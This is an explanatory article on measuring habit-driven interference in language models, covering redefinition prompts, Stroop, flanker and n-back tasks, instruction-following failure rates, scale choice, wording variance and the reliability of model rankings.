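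A more specific word, such as "ladder", would be a useful second control. It has strong associations, but none with hospitals or forests. If interference were much smaller against "ladder" than against "class", part of the original effect would come from the difficulty of redefining any specific word. In human experiments, researchers usually also match neutral words to colour words on length and frequency. For example, Curtis and colleagues paired "press" with "green" and "act" with "red".

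A control word also has to suit the item. "Class" is a sensible substitute for "doctor", but another item defines "teacher" as "ocean", and its habitual answer is "school". There, "class" would trigger the habit it was supposed to remove, making the interference look smaller than it is. To avoid this, the paper draws control words from a separate list for each item and averages over six of them.

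### Measuring interference step by step

For each item, the experiment involves four steps:

1. Give the model the conflict prompt, which defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a related word. Record the log-probabilities of "forest" and "hospital" as the next text.
2. Replace "doctor" with a control word in both places and record the same two log-probabilities. Do this for six control words.
3. Calculate the margin for each prompt, average the six control margins, and subtract the conflict margin.
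4. Remove the definition, ask for a word related to "doctor", and record how strongly the model prefers "hospital" to "forest". This is the prior strength.

In symbols, with *S* for the log-probability margin:

Interference = (average *S* over the control prompts) − (*S* in the conflict prompt)

For the doctor item, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, had a margin of about 16.64 nats (natural-logarithm units) averaged over the control words and 8.03 nats with "doctor". The interference is the difference, 8.61 nats. Using "class" as the only control would have given a margin of 16.78 nats and interference of 8.75 nats, so averaging over the control words made little difference for this item.

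A margin of 8.03 means that the model assigned "forest", the instructed answer, about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital". A test that only compared which answer was more likely would have found no problem. With the control words, however, "forest" was about 17 million times as likely, so the habit had reduced the ratio by a factor of roughly 5,500.

Interference reverses the preference only when it is larger than the control margin. An effect of 2 nats changes the answer if the control margin is 1 nat, but not if it is 16. Estimating how often a model will get a definition wrong therefore requires the margins themselves as well as the difference between them. The difference is more useful for detecting a habit's influence before it causes errors.

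The design has no congruent condition, so it measures interference but not facilitation. A congruent prompt could define "doctor" as "hospital". It would need its own control, with "class" defined as "hospital", because the instructed answer would be different. The margin in both prompts would be the log-probability of "hospital" minus that of "forest". Facilitation would be the congruent margin minus the control margin.

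### Interference across models and kinds of redefinition

The experiment presented all 176 items in four formats: a rule in a game, a glossary entry, a term in a technical document, and a definition that applies to one passage. It tested 11 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, OLMo and Mistral series. Some were base models and others were instruction-tuned. Each model was tested on all 704 combinations of item and format, for a total of 7,744 measurements.

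Average interference was positive for every model, from 1.31 nats for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B to 2.71 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. The doctor item showed unusually strong interference, since the average for the same model was 2.56 nats. Instruction-tuned models showed less interference than their base versions in all three pairs with 7 or 9 billion parameters, but more in both smaller pairs.

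The results varied considerably with the kind of redefinition:

| Kind of redefinition | Example (habitual answer) | Items | Mean interference | Share of measurements above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | "Small" means "big" ("tiny") | 80 | 1.16 | 70% |
| Arbitrary | "Apple" means "river" ("fruit") | 36 | 3.97 | 92% |
| Another sense or entity | "Jaguar" means "car" ("animal") | 30 | 2.66 | 86% |
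| Technical term | "Thread" means "process" ("sewing") | 30 | 2.54 | 84% |

Not all of these items oppose a habit in every model. One defines "Python" as "programming" and treats "snake" as the habitual answer, but a model trained on a lot of code may well associate "Python" with programming already, which would make the item closer to congruent for that model. This is a good reason to measure prior strength separately for each model instead of relying on the experimenter's idea of the usual meaning.

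Mean interference also varied by format, from 3.15 nats for game rules to 2.06 for glossaries, 1.94 for definitions limited to a passage and 1.75 for technical documents. Some individual models varied much more. The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B had the most interference of all 11 models with game rules, at 5.00 nats, but the second least with glossaries, at 0.87. Comparing the models on only one format could easily have ranked them in a different order.

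The choice between adding and averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens made less difference. Averaging left all 11 model means positive, between 1.32 and 2.65, but it changed the sign of one result, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B's interference on antonyms, from 0.34 to −0.59.

### Prior strength as a dose

A positive average shows that models favoured the instructed answer less when the redefined word was familiar, but not that the habitual association was the cause. "Doctor" is more specific than "class", and models may be less likely to follow redefinitions of specific words. That could produce a positive average even if the association between "doctor" and hospitals had no effect.

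If the association causes the interference, a word that strongly favours its habitual answer should produce more interference than one that favours it weakly. If the interference instead comes from a general reluctance to redefine specific words, there is no obvious reason to expect this difference.

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* found that each additional nat of prior strength went with 0.114 nats more interference, after adjustment for word frequency, number of tokens, prompt format, kind of redefinition, model series, model size, instruction tuning, and whether the model already preferred the instructed answer without the definition. The 7,744 measurements come from only 176 items and 11 models, so they are far from independent. Allowing for similarities within items and within models gives a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.21. The relation is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

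The slope is also fairly small, at 0.114. If the definition of "doctor" had no effect on a model, the model's conflict margin would be roughly its prior preference with the sign reversed, and each additional nat of prior strength would lower the margin by a full nat. The measured slope suggests that the definition removes most of the habit's influence but leaves about a ninth of it. Prior strength varied by more than 20 nats across items and models, so the remaining influence could still amount to about 2 nats, which is comparable to the average effect.

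This evidence is still correlational. Words with strong associations may differ from other words in ways that the adjustment missed. The measure of prior strength is also imperfect, because a preference for "hospital" over "forest" partly reflects how common the two words are. Also asking the model for a word related to "class", without any definition, and subtracting its preference for "hospital" on that prompt would give a cleaner measure.

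Antonyms showed no reliable sign that stronger habits caused more interference. Their slope was only 0.026, with an interval from −0.017 to 0.070, whereas the slopes for the other three kinds ranged from 0.150 to 0.202, and the lowest of their intervals began at 0.08. Noisy data alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lack of a clear slope for antonyms, especially since they are the largest group of items.

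Antonyms did show interference on average, so something about familiar words made their definitions harder to follow. But the dose argument does not support habit as the cause for antonyms. One possible reason is that the question was worded differently, with "a synonym of" the word in antonym items and "a word related to" it in the others. Another is that "small" is closely associated with both "big" and "tiny", so familiarity may help both answers. Using the same question for every kind of redefinition would test the first explanation.

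The exception does not weaken the evidence for the other three kinds, but it rules out treating 0.114 as a general constant. It also matters for the paper's other experiment, which copied internal activity from control prompts into conflict prompts, because that experiment used only antonyms.

An earlier study, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), found a similar relation between confidence and resistance to new information. It asked models, including GPT-4o, to write answers to factual questions with and without a document, which often contained a deliberately altered answer. For each rise of 10 percentage points in the probability of a model's original answer, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. But a confident model was often right to reject the document, so this resistance is not necessarily a failure of control. In tests with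 GPT-4, the relation was steeper when the prompt invited the model to use its own judgement than when it demanded strict adherence to the document. A test of habit should therefore make clear that the new definition applies.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how easily context changes a model's answers. Its susceptibility score for a question about a person or place is the average amount, in nats, by which many contexts shift the model's probabilities. A score of 0 means that context has no effect. In the model they examined most closely, questions about more familiar people and places had lower scores. The experimenter does not have to choose a habitual answer to use this score, but it measures how a model responds to context, which is close to what an interference test is meant to explain. Prior strength is the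 better predictor because it comes from a prompt without the instruction.

### Longer prompts and larger models

The prompts in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* are only a few sentences long, while a real contract may define a term many pages before using it. The experiment also compares the probabilities of two fixed answers instead of letting the model write freely. A model told that "doctor" means "forest" could sensibly give "tree" as a related word. The margin excludes that answer, so it does not measure how often a model would follow the definition in practice. The models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so they are well behind the strongest current ones.

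He and colleagues tested eight larger or newer models with prompts that put up to about 128,000 tokens between the opening passage and the sentence about the beans. The models generated a single letter as each answer. To find each model's default reading, the researchers replaced the opening passage with an uninformative note and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, running without extended reasoning, chose the correct reading only 80.6% of the time when the passage opposed its default. When asked directly, it identified the scene in 98.9% of the same cases, so forgetting the passage explains few of the errors. Some other models chose correctly every time. When the passage agreed with the default, every model was right at least 97.7% of the time.

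These results suggest that habits can still matter in long prompts and in some much more capable models. They cannot show whether the interference measured with "doctor" and "class" would be as large there, because the comparison has no neutral expression and records only which reading the model chose. Extending the redefinition experiment would be straightforward for any model that provides log-probabilities. The definition would go at the start of a long document and the question about the word at the end, with the same document used for "doctor" and "class".

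## Checking competence and scoring the congruency effect

The control prompts in the previous section also check competence. If a model told that "class" means "forest" still prefers "hospital", its habits with the word "doctor" can't be the reason. It either did not understand the definition or could not do the task, so an interference score for it would mean very little.

Psychologists guard against this with careful instructions, demonstrations and practice trials. Participants can also ask questions if they are confused, but a language model usually answers without asking for clarification.

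### A low score on a different task

The n-back task tests working memory, the ability to hold and update information for a short time. People see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the letter *n* places earlier. In 2024, Dongyu Gong and colleagues gave the task to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model. The model's accuracy fell sharply as *n* rose from 1 to 3, and the researchers concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, similar to a person's.

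In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) doubted this. They gave the same letter sequences to GPT-3.5 and seven open models, and asked for answers that named the earlier letter, such as "f and e are different". These answers showed which letter the model had looked up, as well as whether its verdict was right. All eight models were perfect at 1-back. At 2-back, Llama 3.1 70B named the correct letter 99% of the time, GPT-3.5 51% and Qwen 1.5 14B 9%.

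When Qwen made an error, it nearly always named the letter one place back, so it was doing the 1-back task well. A person who made these errors would seem to have misunderstood the instructions, and nobody would treat their score as a measure of memory.

To test understanding more directly, Hu and Lewis gave the 2-back instructions to the best model, the worst and one in between, with and without a worked example of 24 letters. They then measured the log-probability each model assigned to three sets of answers, correct for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back respectively. Llama favoured the 2-back answers with the instructions alone. Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized Google model, favoured them only after the worked example. Qwen favoured the 1-back answers either way.

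Gemma began the sequence with mostly 2-back answers but switched to mostly 1-back answers about halfway through. Averaging accuracy over the whole sequence hides this switch, so plotting accuracy by position is worthwhile whenever a model answers many items in one conversation.

"Misunderstanding" may not be quite the right word for Qwen's errors, because Hu and Lewis also attribute them to a strong prior preference for 1-back answers, which sounds much like a habit. The errors alone don't show which description is better. An interference test can check this with neutral items, which give the same instruction where no habit opposes it.

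Hu and Lewis also tried the kind of practice people get, with short sequences and a correction after each mistake. Qwen failed to get two in a row right within ten attempts. Llama passed, but then named the correct letter on only 62% of 3-back items, compared with 93% after the ordinary worked example. Practice can evidently change a model's performance, sometimes for the worse. Running the check in a separate conversation avoids this, since nothing carries over into the test.

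### Reversed instructions

A model also has to be able to do the underlying task. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, build this requirement into the score. They tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a series of open models from Alibaba, with an ordinary instruction and a reversed one for each of three tasks:

- In multiple-choice questions, the reversed instruction is to choose an incorrect option.
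- In sentiment classification, where the model labels a text positive or negative, it is to give the opposite label.
- In arithmetic word problems, it is to give twice the answer.

Their Instruction-Following Failure Rate (IFFR) counts only the items that a model gets right under the ordinary instruction:

IFFR = (items with the original correct answer under both instructions) ÷ (items correct under the ordinary instruction)

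If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and still gives the correct answer to 60 of those 80 when told to answer incorrectly, its IFFR is 75%. The IFFR excludes the 20 questions the model originally got wrong, because otherwise a weak model would seem to follow the reversed instruction whenever it made an ordinary mistake.

The table gives results for RACE-Middle, a set of reading questions for middle-school students, and MultiArith, a set of 180 arithmetic problems. Each figure is an average over three wordings of the instruction.

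| Model size | RACE-Middle accuracy (%) | RACE-Middle IFFR (%) | MultiArith accuracy (%) | MultiArith IFFR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 70.15 | 95.72 | 8.70 | 60.69 |
| 2B | 81.11 | 97.97 | 5.93 | 21.51 |
| 4B | 90.62 | 80.74 | 48.33 | 19.91 |
| 9B | 92.76 | 25.09 | 78.33 | 5.19 |
| 27B | 95.01 | 4.15 | 97.04 | 17.73 |

On RACE-Middle, the smallest model almost always chose the correct option again when told not to, while the largest almost never did. Ordinary accuracy rose by only 25 points from the smallest model to the largest, so it is a poor indicator of this change.

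MultiArith is the main exception. The 27B model solved nearly every problem but returned the undoubled answer more often than the 9B model did. Farajidizaji and Raina interpret this as the largest model sometimes reverting to the familiar task. However, the two rates come from different sets of problems. The 9B model solved about 141 of the 180 and failed to double about 7 of those answers, while the 27B model solved about 175 and failed to double about 31. The extra 34 or so problems may be harder to solve, and their answers harder to double, which could also explain the difference. Comparing the models only on problems that both solved would test this.

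The small models' rates on MultiArith mean very little, since the 2B model solved only about 11 problems.

A low IFFR does not show that a model followed the reversed instruction. If the correct answer is 12, a model told to double it might write 24, 20 or 12, and the IFFR counts only 12 as a failure. On four-option questions, a model that reacted to the reversed instruction by guessing would have an IFFR of about 25%, which is what the 9B model scored on RACE-Middle. With two sentiment labels, guessing gives 50%. It would be better to score whether the model gave the instructed answer, wherever there is one, and to report the IFFR expected from guessing next to the measured IFFR.

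The study has no neutral condition. The models had to give doubled answers without showing any working, and an extra calculation can cause errors even when habit plays no part. A neutral condition could use a matched problem, such as how many apples two identical baskets hold, which needs the same doubling but does not reverse the question.

### Why congruent items are a poor check

Congruent items are a poor competence check, even though every interference task has them. *CogBattery* illustrates the problem. It compares 54 open models from 23 families, ranging from 0.36 to 141 billion parameters, with published human data on 13 psychological tasks. For the Stroop and flanker tasks, models received the same sequences of items as three of the human participants, with no time limit. The Stroop task was presented as text, with a written colour label in place of the ink.

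To pass the Stroop check, a model had to do better than chance on congruent items, and 51 of the 54 did. A model that only read the words would also pass, so *CogBattery* treats passing as a minimum level of performance, not proof of comprehension.

The flanker results suggest that such a check can even widen the difference between models and people. In this version, the model reports the direction of the central arrow in a row. Conflict raised the models' error rate by 12.5 percentage points and people's by 5.9. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 13.7 points, so it is unclear whether models in general were more affected. Only 18 models passed the congruent check, and among them the gap was 31.9 points, with an interval from 17.6 to 46.7.

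A likely reason is that the check selects for the error it is meant to rule out. A model that always answers "left" is right about half the time in both conditions, so it fails the check and shows no congruency effect. A model that copies the outer arrows is always right on congruent items and always wrong on incongruent ones, so it passes the check and shows the largest possible congruency effect. Reusing the same items does not explain the gap, which was about as large when the check and the score used separate items.

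Requiring good performance on incongruent items would be no better, because it would exclude the models with the most interference. Neutral items avoid both problems, and *CogBattery* includes them in its flanker task but not in its Stroop task. For redefined words, the control prompts already check competence. A direct question about the instruction is also useful, like the one He and colleagues used to show that a model had not forgotten the opening passage. Such a question can show that the model has the information, but not that it can act on it.

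Whatever the check, researchers should set the pass mark before looking at the congruency effects, and they should still report results for the models that fail.

### What the errors were

On an incongruent item, the model can err by giving the habitual answer or some other wrong answer. Only the habitual answer is evidence of the habit.

In the Stroop task of *CogBattery*, models answered 55.5% of incongruent items correctly and gave the word on 37.6%. They made other errors on the remaining 6.9%, close to their 7.4% error rate on congruent items, so almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from repeating the word. People gave the word on 4.2% of incongruent items and another wrong answer on about 3.3%, so the word accounts for a smaller share of their errors.

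This is good evidence that the word caused the errors, but it does not show how. A model that writes "red" may understand the task but name the word anyway, which is a Stroop error in the usual sense. It may instead have taken the word to be the colour it should report, in which case it is doing a different task, like Qwen with 1-back.

The average of 37.6% is similarly ambiguous. Every model may have repeated the word on about three items in eight, or about three models in eight may have repeated it every time. The second pattern would look more like misunderstanding. Every family repeated the word more often than people did, so the excess does not come from a few unusual families, but a histogram of individual models would be much more informative than the average.

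The nine models with at least 27 billion parameters did much better. On average, they repeated the word 8.9 points more often than people, though only four of the nine exceeded the human rate. Their congruency effect was 4.3 points larger than people's, with an interval from −3.1 to 14.2. This interval is compatible with anything from slightly less interference than in people to nearly four times as much.

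### Accuracy and log-odds

Across all 54 models, the congruency effect in the Stroop task was 37.1 percentage points, against 5.1 for people. The ratio of about seven depends on measuring the effect in percentage points, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the word interfered seven times as much with the models.

The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, *p*/(1 − *p*). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. They are zero at 50% accuracy and increase without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

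| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent accuracy | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Incongruent accuracy | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Congruency effect in accuracy | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Congruent odds | 40.7 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| Incongruent odds | 12.3 to 1 | 1.25 to 1 |
| Congruency effect in log-odds | 1.19 | 2.31 |

In log-odds, the congruency effect is about twice as large for the models as for people, rather than seven times as large. Conflict reduced the odds of a correct answer by a factor of about 10 for the models and about 3.3 for people.

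On the accuracy scale, a fall from 98% to 93% counts the same as a fall from 60% to 55%. This is right for estimating how many extra errors conflict will cause in a thousand requests. It is less convincing as a measure of how strongly habit competes with the instruction, because when a system is nearly always right, the correct answer's advantage over the habitual one has to shrink a lot before the system makes many errors.

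The log-odds scale assumes that equal influences multiply the odds by equal factors. *New relevance and significance measures to replace p-values* gives the example that a rise from 50% to 55% is about as large in log-odds as a rise from 10% to 12%. The scale is similar to the log-probability margin, which is also the logarithm of a ratio. If a model had only two possible answers and chose between them in proportion to their probabilities, the margin would equal the log-odds of the instructed answer. A Stroop task with several colours fits that description less well, and habit may not multiply the odds by a constant factor in either people or models.

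The table converts each group's average accuracy to log-odds, which is different from averaging the log-odds of its members. Suppose two models answer 98% and 12% of incongruent items correctly. Their average accuracy is 55%, which gives log-odds of 0.20, but their separate log-odds are 3.89 and −1.99, which average 0.95. The figures of 2.31 and 1.19 therefore describe the group means, not a typical model or person. An analysis of the full data should calculate the effect separately for each model and each person.

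Psychologists have long known about this dependence on scale. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a made-up memory experiment in which accuracy falls faster in one condition than in another. He showed that the difference in the rate of forgetting could persist, disappear or reverse, depending on how the quality of a memory translates into the probability of a correct response. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100-kilometre drive. Driving 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes if the original speed is 40 km/h, but only about 14 minutes if it is 60 km/h.

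When one model is better on congruent items and another is better on incongruent items, the first has the larger congruency effect on any scale that keeps the scores in order. In an invented example, model A answers 95% of congruent and 60% of incongruent items correctly, and model B answers 90% and 80%. Both of B's scores lie between A's, so A has the larger effect on any such scale.

People were better in both conditions in *CogBattery*, so its comparison is not of this kind. The models' effect is larger in both accuracy and log-odds, but a scale that stretched differences near 100% more than log-odds does could reverse the result. *CogBattery* shows that conflict caused more extra errors in models than in people, but concluding that the underlying interference was greater requires an argument for a particular scale.

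### Scores near the limits

If a model answers every congruent and incongruent item correctly, its congruency effect in accuracy is zero. This may mean that the habit has no influence, or that its influence is too weak to change any answer. On the "doctor" item, for example, the habit reduced the model's preference for "forest" by 8.61 nats, but the model still strongly preferred it.

Switching to log-odds does not solve the problem of perfect scores, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. A common correction adds half an item to both the correct and the incorrect counts. A perfect score on 100 items then becomes log(100.5/0.5), or 5.3, and a perfect score on 1,000 items becomes 7.6. If a model got 1,000 congruent items and 100 incongruent items all right, the correction would create a congruency effect of 2.3, as large as the models' effect in the table. Using equal numbers of items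 in the two conditions prevents this error, but when accuracy is near 100%, the size of the effect still depends partly on the number of items.

A similar problem arises at the bottom of the scale, where a model that guesses on both congruent and incongruent items shows no congruency effect, whatever its habits. A competence check helps with this problem but not with the one at the top of the scale.

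Wagenmakers and colleagues treat ceiling and floor effects as one case of the wider scale problem and show that comparisons can be misleading even without them. Removing models with perfect scores therefore does not fully solve the problem. Near the ceiling, the margin is the better measure if log-probabilities are available; otherwise, the items can be made harder.

### Wordings, items and families as samples

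Testing one wording on a thousand items can give a precise result, but one that might not hold for other wordings. Farajidizaji and Raina used three wordings of every reversed instruction, and the mid-sized models' results varied greatly between them. On FinancialPhraseBank, a set of financial news sentences, the 9B model had an average IFFR of 57.29% with a standard deviation of 47.46 points, so the highest and lowest of the three scores must be at least 82 points apart. A researcher who had tried only one wording could have reported almost complete success or almost complete failure. For the 27B model, the standard deviation on the same sentences was only 1.28 points.

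More items would not have revealed this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, sets out why. Leaving aside factors such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, the variance of an average score for one model is roughly:

Variance = (item variance)/*N* + (wording variance)/*V* + (item-by-wording variance)/(*N* × *V*) + (repeat variance)/(*N* × *V* × *R*)

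*N* is the number of items, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of times the model answers each prompt. Increasing *N* does not reduce the second term. Suppose wordings differ by a standard deviation of 5 points and items by 40, and ignore the last two terms. With one wording and 100 items, the true standard error is 6.4 points, but the usual calculation, which considers only items, gives 4. With 10,000 items, the true standard error is 5.0 points and the usual calculation gives 0.4, so it understates the error more as items are added.

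Researchers have to measure the variation due to wording for each test. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Messing found average accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% for four wordings, and most of the uncertainty came from the questions. Asking every question three times was a wasteful use of the budget there. A small pilot with several wordings will usually show where the variation comes from.

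The wordings must all express the same instruction, which rules out pairs like "means" and "may mean". A wording changes the congruency effect in accuracy if it lowers accuracy only on incongruent items, but not if it lowers accuracy by 5 points on both congruent and incongruent items. The analysis should therefore estimate how much the effect itself changes between wordings.

A mixed-effects model can do this. It is a regression that estimates an average effect together with the variation around it:

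Log-odds of a correct answer = baseline + (congruency effect × *C*)

*C* is 1 for congruent items and 0 for incongruent ones. The baseline can vary by item, wording and model family, and so can the congruency effect wherever the design includes both conditions. Barr, Levy and colleagues ran a Monte Carlo study of such analyses in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* and found that conclusions generalise best when the regression includes all such variation that the design justifies. If the effect varies between wordings but the regression treats it as constant, the result will look more certain than it is.

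Models need the same treatment when the claim is about language models in general. Models in the same family, such as Llama or Qwen, share much of their design and training, so ten of them are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *CogBattery* therefore draws whole families at random, with replacement, and recalculates the average 5,000 times. Its 95% interval for the excess Stroop effect in models, 24.7 to 44.8 points, reflects the variation among 23 families. The nine largest models come from only six families, which is one reason their interval is so wide. Farajidizaji and Raina tested a single family, so their results provide little evidence about how size affects other families.

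*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) recommends treating models as a random sample when making inferences about models in general, and as fixed when only a specific set is of interest. Someone choosing between two particular chatbots would therefore treat them as fixed. The paper also points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt on one model supports conclusions only about that prompt and that model.

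With three wordings or six families, any estimate of the variation between them is rough. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) advises against conventional cluster-robust standard errors when there are few groups, and suggests bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses. A simple sensitivity analysis is to calculate one congruency effect per family, show them all, and check whether leaving out any one family changes the conclusion.

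### Ranking models by their congruency effects

A test can show a clear average effect and still rank individuals poorly. This is called the reliability paradox, after *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017). The Stroop effect, for example, is about as dependable as any finding in psychology, and nearly every group of people shows it. But if most people have an effect of similar size, small measurement errors are enough to change their ranking.

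Hedge and colleagues had two groups of students, with about 50 in each analysis, complete the Stroop and flanker tasks twice, three weeks apart. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

Reliability = (variance between people) ÷ (variance between people + error variance + variance between sessions)

A value of 1 means that repeated measurements agree perfectly, and a value near 0 means that they provide almost no information about how people differ.

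| Response-time measure | Reliability, first group | Reliability, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop, congruent items | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Stroop, incongruent items | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Stroop congruency effect | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Flanker, congruent items | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Flanker, incongruent items | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flanker congruency effect | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The congruency effect was less reliable than the two scores it came from, even though each participant had completed 240 trials per condition. This is partly a result of subtraction. People who are fast on congruent items tend to be fast on incongruent ones too, so subtracting one score from the other removes much of the variation between people but leaves the measurement error from both scores. Having less variation between people helps an experimenter estimate the average effect more precisely, but it makes ranking people harder.

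A useful way to check the reliability of a model ranking is to divide the items into two sets, preferably with different wordings, and see whether the models rank in the same order on both. In the redefinition experiment, for instance, the rank of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B depended heavily on the prompt format. Repeating the same test, the obvious way to measure reliability in people, is less useful here because a language model that always picks its most probable token gives mostly the same answers each time. The apparent reliability would be close to perfect even if the ranking depended on the choice of items.

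Models can differ from one another far more than students do, which makes some rankings easy, such as placing a model with an IFFR of 96% above one with 4%. The paradox is more likely to apply to a group of strong models that all have small effects. If their true effects lie between 2 and 4 points and the measurement error is 3 points, their ranking would be mostly noise, even if the average effect were clearly above zero.

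Low reliability also weakens observed correlations with other measures. The expected observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.7, it is only 0.26. Hedge and colleagues calculate that detecting it would require 113 participants instead of 29, and there are not that many independent families of language models to test. *CogBattery* partly avoids the problem by using average accuracy over the Stroop conditions instead of the congruency effect when it examines how performance on different tasks is related. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* adds that unreliable measures also weaken differences between groups, so comparing base models with instruction-tuned ones does not avoid the problem.

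More trials generally improve reliability. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* tracked this improvement in over 250 people and found that some tasks become reliable with far fewer trials than others. It is easy to give a language model more trials, provided they are new items and not repeats. Redesigning the task may help more. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* modified a flanker task and a combined Simon and Stroop task to encourage people to process the conflicting information, and obtained reliable differences between individuals in fewer than 100 trials per task.

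## Raising the difficulty: long lists, model size and reasoning

Strong models also need redesigned tasks because they get nearly every item in the ordinary ones right. As the previous section explained, scores this close to the ceiling reveal little about a habit's influence. GPT-6 Astra followed the new definition on 99.8% of Redefine items. In *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026), two open models, one Qwen and one Gemma, scored 100% on a text version of the Stroop task.

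If log-probabilities are unavailable, an experimenter can make the items harder by lengthening the word list or adding a second conflict to each item. Testing smaller models, or limiting how much a model reasons before it answers, can also bring scores below the ceiling.

The extra difficulty has to come from the conflict, though. A longer list might lower accuracy simply because it is long, so it needs a neutral list of the same length for comparison. CogLoadBench, a benchmark in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026), applies the same principle to reasoning problems. It keeps the problem fixed and varies the number of distractors around it separately from how closely they resemble the problem. Length alone does not always lower accuracy. The two models in *Logical subspace in LLMs* also scored 100% when they had to pick which of two words had appeared in a list, whether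 the list had 8 words or 48.

### Colour naming in long lists

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, found that models which could name the ink colours of a few words failed badly on longer lists. The journal PNAS Nexus published the final version in June 2026. The main experiment used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which accept images. Each image contained between 1 and 40 words, and the model had to either read them or name their colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, lists five conditions:

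- congruent lists, with every word in its own colour
- incongruent lists, with every word in a different colour
- mixed lists, with some words of each kind
- neutral lists of office-related words
- strings of Xs

On the incongruent lists, GPT-4o named 91% of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57% with 10, 22% with 20 and 15% with 40, according to TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76% with 20 words and 24% with 40. People stay at around 95% even in tests lasting up to an hour.

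Mixed lists were harder still. The PNAS Nexus press release *AI fails classic attention test* reports accuracy close to 0% on the conflicting words in these lists. Press accounts have confused the two kinds of list. Dolan describes the lists as incongruent and gives accuracies of 1% for GPT-4o with 20 and 40 words and 10% for Claude with 40. Those figures contradict the 22%, 15% and 24% above but fit the press release's description of mixed lists, so they probably come from mixed lists.

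Low scores can have different causes. If there were four possible colours, a model that guessed would get about 25% right, while a model that read every word would get every conflicting item wrong. Claude's 24% could therefore come from guessing, but a score near zero could not. The researchers have changed how they describe the drop in accuracy. An abstract in *Supplementary Materials* (Patel, Wang and Fan, 2025) describes accuracy as falling "toward chance levels", while the published abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes a "near-total performance collapse". Dolan reports that the models had gone back to reading the words.

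### What the strings of Xs rule out

Both models named the colours in long lists of Xs almost perfectly, so neither list length alone nor difficulty identifying colours explains the collapse. They also read the words almost perfectly, so the words were legible.

Accuracy on the congruent lists stayed high too, but reading the words would have given the same result.

Both models named colours more accurately in the neutral conditions than in the incongruent one, which is consistent with interference from meaning. The comparison with the Xs could have other explanations. As in human experiments, Xs may make interference look larger than unrelated words do, so the office words are a better baseline.

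We also cannot use the Xs to tell a strong habit from a fading instruction. Suppose the instruction to name colours loses influence as the model writes more answers. The model would probably still name the colours of the Xs, because there is little else to say about them, but it would start reading the colour words. The scores would look the same if the instruction kept its full influence and the habit of reading grew stronger.

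In the list format, the model writes all its answers in one reply, and each answer becomes part of the text it continues. Once it has read a few words instead of naming their colours, that pattern may make it more likely to read the next one. Putting the same 40 words in 40 separate images, each with its own prompt, would remove this influence. It would also be closer to how people do the task, since they look at the words roughly one at a time.

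In one conversation in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a list of ten conflicting words with no instructions. Although it recognised the Stroop task, it got only seven right when it tried to match each word with its colour. A single conversation without an instruction is weak evidence of how well the model follows instructions.

### The claim that transformers lack executive control

Patel and colleagues take the collapse as evidence that attention has no equivalent of executive control, another name for cognitive control. Attention is an operation that gives each part of the input a weight and combines the parts according to those weights. Their conclusion would apply to almost all large language models, because almost all are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention.

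In Dolan's article, Patel explains the difference by saying that instructions act as soft constraints in transformers, while human executive control imposes hard ones. An instruction to name colours can reduce the weight a transformer gives to the written word, but the word still interferes with the answer. Human executive control, in Patel's account, prioritises the goal from the start and inhibits the habitual answer. A soft constraint may be enough for five words but fails as interference accumulates. The researchers therefore attribute the weakness to the architecture and don't expect larger models and more data to fix it in general.

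*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes a similar argument from neuroscience. In one family of brain models, a separate circuit controls which information reaches later processing. A transformer's attention weights rank information in the same operation that retrieves it, so no independent circuit can block information.

Cohen and colleagues' influential network model of human control has no hard gate either. The instruction only adds a bias in favour of colour naming, yet the network still names the right colour. Graded bias is therefore enough for control over single items, at least in a simulation. Patel and colleagues could reply that the network, unlike a transformer, has units designed for the task, but that objection is separate from the one about soft constraints.

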